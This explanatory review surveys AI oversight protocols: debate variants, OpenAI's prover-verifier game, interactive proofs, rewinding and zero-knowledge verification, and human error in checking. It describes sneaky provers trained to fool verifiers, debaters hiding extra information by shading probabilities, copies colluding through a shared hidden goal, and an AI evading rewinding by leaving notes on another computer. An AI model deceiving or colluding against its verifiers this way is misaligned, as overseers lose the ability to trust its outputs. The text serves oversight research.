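In 2025 the same three researchers introduced *prover-estimator debate*, which covers more kinds of question. One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true, so the second AI doesn't have to find the false one. This works if the breakdown is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates can't overturn the conclusion.

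The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol may still fail on a particular one. And the best strategy for the AI that checks the claim can depend in complicated ways on what its dishonest opponent does.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both weaknesses for the same class of problems. In the paper's main example, Alice defends an assumption in a piece of social science research. Everyone agrees that the assumption is justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it.

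Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 qualify. If the assumption is not justified, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false claim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. After 16 independent picks, his chance of finding at least one is over 99%.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 qualify, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and a random pick would have only a 2% chance of finding it. Under the new rule, Alice loses if Bob shows that her breakdown is too sensitive to individual errors.

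Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 when Alice says that two-thirds of the papers qualify. Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. The debate can continue by breaking the chosen claim into smaller ones, and each level multiplies the chance by another 1/ρ. With three levels and ρ = 4, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, so 300 runs catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99³ (about 970,000) of the smallest claims.

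Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The researchers also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only through questions and answers. With d levels, the number of questions any such protocol needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ.

The rule deals with obfuscated arguments by disqualifying any argument that could hide a flaw, rather than finding the flaw. A chain of 1,024 steps that all have to be right is as sensitive as an argument can be, so Alice could not use it even if it were correct. Li and colleagues think this restriction is natural, because an argument that relies on imprecise human judgments at every step shouldn't fail when one of them is wrong. This is a good reason in social science but not in mathematics, where long chains are normal and a proof checker is a better tool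 anyway.

All of these protocols also treat human judgments on the final questions as the standard of truth. The people in the detective-story experiment were often wrong even though they could read both sides. The guarantees would apply to judges like them only if the final questions were simple enough for people to answer reliably, and finding such questions may be the hardest part of using debate outside mathematics.

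### True statements with another purpose

A debater that never lies can still influence the judge by choosing which true things to say. Suppose two AIs debate whether a medicine is safe, and one of them, Alice, correctly argues that it is. Alice could cite trials by several companies, but cites only those by one manufacturer and describes them in flattering detail. The judge correctly concludes that the medicine is safe, but also forms a better opinion of that manufacturer.

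Holland and colleagues show mathematically that Alice, one of the debaters in doubly-efficient debate, can convey information unrelated to the question without losing the debate. Her probabilities have to be accurate only to within a small margin, so she can encode the information by shading each one slightly up or down. Each adjustment may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

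They propose having the other AI look for small deviations that persist over a series of steps. This leaves less room for such deviations but requires more work from the judge. Their result concerns how much extra information the transcript contains, not whether a human judge would notice it or act on it. It is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than the experiment with detective stories, where the choice of style changed people's verdicts. But it shows that a protocol can guarantee a correct verdict without controlling everything the judge learns from the debate.

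### Opposed incentives and shared knowledge

Debate relies mainly on independence of incentives, one of the four senses of independence in the opening section. The judge is separate from the debaters but may be too weak to find their mistakes on its own. The critic is strong enough to find them, but it is usually another copy of the generator. Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues used the same model on both sides, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of parameters to play both roles.

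An error that both debaters share is therefore likely to go unchallenged. Suppose the model has learned the wrong melting point for an alloy, and Alice uses it to design an engine part. Bob would gain by exposing the mistake but believes the same figure. Bob will probably endorse the design if free to agree. If rewarded only for objecting, Bob will raise some other objection, which a sensible judge will dismiss. More rounds wouldn't help, because neither debater has any reason to mention the melting point.

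Elasky and colleagues found this weakness in practice. Their critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions. In the pairs where debate helped, the judges scored within three points of the critics, so they seem to have adopted the critics' blind spots along with their insights. As with any two checkers, the benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated.

A critic from another developer, or one with its own documents, would bring some different knowledge. But in preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, outside models that did not train alongside the generator worked no better than having no critic, presumably because they failed to keep up with its new tricks. A critic that trains with the generator learns to answer those tricks, but if the two share parameters, they are also likely to share misconceptions.

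Debate provides the most independent check when the judge can test the critic's objection without trusting either side. In some of the programming debates, the critic named an input on which the proposed program would fail. A judge with a computer could run the program on that input to confirm the error, which takes less work than finding it. The judge has no comparable test for an objection that an essay is misleading.

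The incentives in debate can also fail. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that even in theory, debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. If two copies of a model already share a hidden goal, they could cooperate to deceive the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore recommend using debate to train models before such goals develop, and are more doubtful about using it to monitor a model that people already have reason to distrust.

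## One untrusted AI convincing a weaker verifier

In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a single AI, choosing questions that will probably expose a false claim however the AI answers. In a debate, a weak judge relies on a second AI to expose the first one's mistakes.

### Questions a liar can answer only by luck

Suppose Rosa is colour-blind and has two socks that look the same to her. An AI with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. Rosa can test the claim without being able to see the difference:

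1. She shows the AI the socks, one in each hand.
2. She puts her hands behind her back and tosses a coin where the camera can't see it. If it lands heads, she swaps the socks.
3. She shows the socks again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the colours differ, the AI can answer correctly every time. If both socks are red, it can only guess and will be right half the time. Rosa rejects the claim at the first wrong answer, so a false claim has about one chance in 1,000 of passing 10 rounds and one in a million of passing 20.

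This test is sound however intelligent the AI is, because intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a hidden coin toss. But Rosa has to hide the toss, and the socks must be alike in every way except color. If one has a loose thread, the AI can pass the test with two red socks.

Interactive proofs can establish much more than this. Adi Shamir showed in the early 1990s that a verifier limited to quick computations can check any claim in PSPACE by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. Debate between perfect debaters can reach the same class.

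### OpenAI's prover-verifier game

Rosa's test works because somebody designed it, but in a *prover-verifier game*, the prover learns to convince and the verifier learns to check through training. Others had tried this idea on small neural networks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. In their game, the prover sends a single message, a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem, and the verifier scores it.

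OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) studies how to train models to write solutions that people can check. A model trained only to get the right answer began to solve each problem in several ways, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible even though the answers were still right. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging these solutions as in judging less optimised ones.

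The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier had used only about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. Each round of the game had two phases:

1. **Verifier training.** The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. **Prover training.** The prover learned two roles, and its instructions told it which one to play. In the helpful role, it earned reward for right solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

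Wrong solutions that fooled the verifier went into the verifier's next training set, so the sneaky prover had to keep finding new tricks. One problem asks for the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly made Shawna 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 is 36. By the third round, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75 for the father's age. The arithmetic in that solution is right, so a checker has to compare it with the question to find the error.

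The design of the reward mattered. If the two roles develop different writing styles, the verifier can learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. This may have happened with one version of the reward. A tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart throughout training, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The version that worked better penalised any solution with a below-average score, whether it was right or wrong. With this version, the classifier could hardly tell the roles apart by the last round.

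To test the effect on people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgments. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end they judged them as well as the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. This is encouraging because the game involved no human judges.

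Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot with 10 people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

Training became unstable and produced gibberish when the verifier was a ten-thousandth the size of the prover. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier too similar to itself, though they had not tuned the settings for every size.

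Soundness has a much weaker meaning here than in Rosa's test. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. After the first round, none could fool a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size, but some could still fool one a thousandth of its size until the fourth round. A longer or cleverer attack might have fooled both. The training also requires problems with known answers. It can help on problems without them only if the clear style carries over, which the study did not test.

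### The price in correct answers

The helpful prover got fewer answers right than the model trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy that researchers call the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. OpenAI reports that the game produced half the improvement that training for correctness alone would have.

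Kim and Lee found a way to avoid most of this cost, which Kirchner and colleagues had suggested but not tried. They first train a *solver* only to get right answers. A second model, the *translator*, then learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. They tested this on grade-school problems with much smaller models, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model as solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifier:

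| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for right answers | 57.0% |
| Prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its text became shorter and better organised over the rounds. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the text more accurately. They also note that their ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

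A translated solution also does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer. This is acceptable for checking the answer, since a valid argument supports it regardless of where the argument came from, but the translation would be a poor way to find out what the solver was doing.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

In OpenAI's game, the verifier reads one message and decides. Rosa could not have tested the AI with a single message, because a written statement that the socks differ proves nothing. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalises the game to several rounds and several provers. With perfect players, a single message can establish only claims in NP, which have short proofs. Several rounds of questions extend this to PSPACE. Using two provers that can't communicate, like suspects in separate interview rooms, extends it further.

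Their first experiment shows why it helps to let the verifier ask questions. The task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points are the same apart from how they are drawn. A good strategy for the verifier is to pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. Verifiers that questioned a single prover learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. Those that received only one message could not use this strategy and did not improve. Debate and the version with two separate provers didn't help either, probably because the strategy is harder to learn with more provers.

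In the second, more realistic experiment, GPT-4o acted as the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program did what its description required. Half of the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. Verifiers that questioned one prover, or two separate ones, were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. But changing the training method also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of that gain may have come from comparing against a badly trained baseline.

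Hammond and Adam-Day prove that their game yields a valid proof system when the verifier does well even on its worst inputs. But ordinary training improves average performance, and a verifier can have an excellent average while a prover fools it every time on a few inputs. They warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety, and note that a powerful model trained to mislead a weaker one could also become better at manipulating people.

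### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate is still useful despite Shamir's theorem, because the theorem requires a complete mathematical description of the problem. Nobody has one for a person's judgment that a contract clause is fair. Theorists treat such a judgment as an *oracle*, a box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. Debate still works when the computation uses an oracle, but its guarantee requires two AIs of equal ability, one of which argues for the truth.

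*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that one untrusted AI is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose an AI sorts 10,000 customer complaints and reports that most of them are about late delivery. The oracle is a person's reading of each complaint. If only 3,000 are about late delivery, the AI must have mislabelled more than 2,000, or a fifth of the total. A person who reads 10 complaints chosen at random has at least an 89% chance of finding a false label, and reading 21 raises the chance to more than 99%.

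The same 21 would be enough for a million complaints, because only the share of false labels matters. But if the true share were just under half, a few false labels could turn it into a majority, and a small sample would almost certainly miss them.

The AI must also not be able to change its labels once it knows which complaints the person will reread. One of the protocols prevents this in three steps:

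1. The AI labels every complaint and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list. It can't later find a different list with the same fingerprint.
2. It proves, by an existing cryptographic method, that the labels on that list lead to the claimed result. The verifier doesn't have to read the list.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The AI reveals them, and the person checks them.

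The number of checks is proportional to 1/ε if the result can be wrong only when at least a share ε of the answers are false. This protocol is secure only against an AI that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is secure against an AI with unlimited computing power, but the verifier has to do more work.

Some such assumption is unavoidable. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had earlier shown that no efficient single-prover protocol works for every computation that uses an oracle. Roughly, if the result can depend on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

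Like the limit on sensitivity in debate, robustness is a natural requirement where human judgments are imprecise. Chen and colleagues suggest making other tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This seems less promising when a single flaw matters, as in one of their own examples, a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one, an AI could hide one bad passage by misreporting three of the 5,000 judgments. The verifier would need about 1,150 random checks for an even chance of finding one of the misreported judgments, which is more work than having one person read the whole contract.

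The verifier must also already have a description of the computation, which for the complaints is to label each one and count. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocols don't cover tasks that people don't know how to do, where an AI's help could be most valuable, and they leave that problem open. They also have not yet tested their protocols or established which real oversight tasks are robust.

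### Rewinding the AI

Guan and colleagues replace the cryptographic fingerprint with control over the computer that runs the AI. After the AI has labelled the complaints, the verifier saves the AI's state and asks about one complaint. The verifier restores that state before each further question, so the AI has no memory of the earlier questions.

The AI therefore can't adjust an answer to fit the others. Because it always starts from the same state, its answers to all possible questions are in effect fixed in advance. The verifier can then test whether those answers support the claimed result, and the person can check a few of them.

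For robust computations, this protocol is secure even against an AI with unlimited computing power. After a one-time step to process the description of the computation, the verifier also does much less work than in the earlier protocol with that level of security. Guan and colleagues question whether it is prudent to rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions when AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. They cite recent results found by AI, including one directed against the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

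They tested the protocol on computations that consult an image classifier up to 67 million times. The verifier typically consulted it only about 76 times, and its chance of accepting a wrong result was at most about one in a trillion. With so few checks, the chance could be that small only if roughly 30% of the answers had to be false to produce a wrong result, so these computations were very robust. The verifier saved computing time only when the computation consulted the classifier more than about seven million times. But if each answer came from a person, needing 76 answers instead of millions would matter far more than the computing time.

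The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. For example, an AI that can write to a file on another computer could leave a note there about each question. The method therefore suits a developer who runs a model on an isolated machine. A customer who reaches a model over the internet would have to trust the provider to do the rewinding.

### Checking a claim without seeing the data

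Rosa learns that her socks differ but not which one is red. She knows the right answer to each of her questions before she asks it, so an honest AI's replies tell her nothing else. Such a proof is called *zero-knowledge*. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, ask whether people could check an AI's work on confidential data this way. An employer could then confirm that a worker's medical records support the verdict "fit to work at heights" without seeing the records. A drug company could prove that a secret molecule passes a set of laboratory tests.

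They prove that this is impossible in general when the claim depends on an oracle, even if the AI and the verifier can both take much longer than the original computation. A version of the drug example shows why. Suppose a dishonest company picks a molecule at random and acts as if it had passed every test. The only way to expose the lie is to test that molecule, so a verifier who can catch the company must have learned what the molecule is. An honest company with a good molecule would behave the same way, so the verifier would learn its molecule too.

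The proof assumes that the test results are random, so nobody can predict them from the molecule's structure. Some real tasks may be easier. Debate doesn't avoid the problem. If both debaters have the confidential data, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the honest debater has it, a version of the same proof applies.

The oracle can solve this problem by signing its answers. The laboratory would attach a digital signature to each result, and the AI would prove that it holds signed results supporting the claim, without revealing them or the molecule. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation that uses an oracle and that the verifier's work stays small. The computation doesn't have to be robust, so signatures could also help where nothing is secret. If each reviewer in the contract example signed their own judgments,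 the AI could not misreport them.

This moves the trust to the laboratory, which must sign only genuine results and keep its signing key safe. The laboratory still sees the molecule.

### When the person makes a mistake

All these protocols assume that the verifier carries out each check correctly, but Rosa might forget which way her coin landed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes what happens when a person questions a single model and sometimes gets a check wrong. The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

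Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a false claim passes every check the person gets wrong. In Rosa's test, q is 0.5. If she does 90% of the checks correctly, a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and passes all five with probability at most 0.55⁵, or about 5%.

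A true claim has the opposite problem, because one botched check can sink it. If the AI always answers properly, the chance that a true claim passes n checks is at least cⁿ. For a test like Rosa's:

| Share of checks done correctly | Number of checks | Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Lowest guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
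| 99% | 10 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | 5.0% | 59% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.3% | 35% |

Human error only slightly weakens the protection against accepting false claims, but it can lead the person to reject many true ones. Adding checks makes these wrong rejections more likely. Someone who does only 90% of the checks correctly can't get both error rates below 10% with this guarantee, however many checks there are.

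One full check may be better or worse than several small ones. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches for a person checking an AI's multiplication of two large matrices (tables of numbers). The person can redo the whole multiplication, or use a shortcut that combines the columns at random and tests whether the totals match. The shortcut misses a wrong result at most half the time. They assume the person does the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves up to a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong result. Five shortcut checks, each done correctly about 99.1% of the time, reduce this maximum to 3.3%. With these five checks, the person accepts a right result at least 91% of the time, even if the AI gives an inadequate reply to 1% of the questions.

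The five small checks meet the targets of at most 5% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, but the full check doesn't. However, the researchers chose the figures for human reliability instead of measuring them. When they halved the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, the full check met both targets too.

The value of q also depends on the task. The main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no clashes. If the schedule must meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them, a random check has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. Even a person who never made a mistake would need about 600 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the schedule to 5%, three times as many as checking every requirement once. For a claim such as "this report is balanced", nobody knows of a set of questions with a reliable value of q.

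A person will also want to follow up on suspicious answers, not just ask random questions. The guarantee still holds if each round has a fixed chance of using a random check. If half of the rounds used a random check that catches a false claim half the time, q, the chance that a false claim survives a round, would be 0.75. Questions that only ask the model to explain itself can help the person decide where to look, but they don't count as evidence.

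Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model in place of the person. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. No people took part, so the simulations give no estimate of c. Using the formula requires measuring how often people do each kind of check correctly, including when the AI is trying to confuse them.
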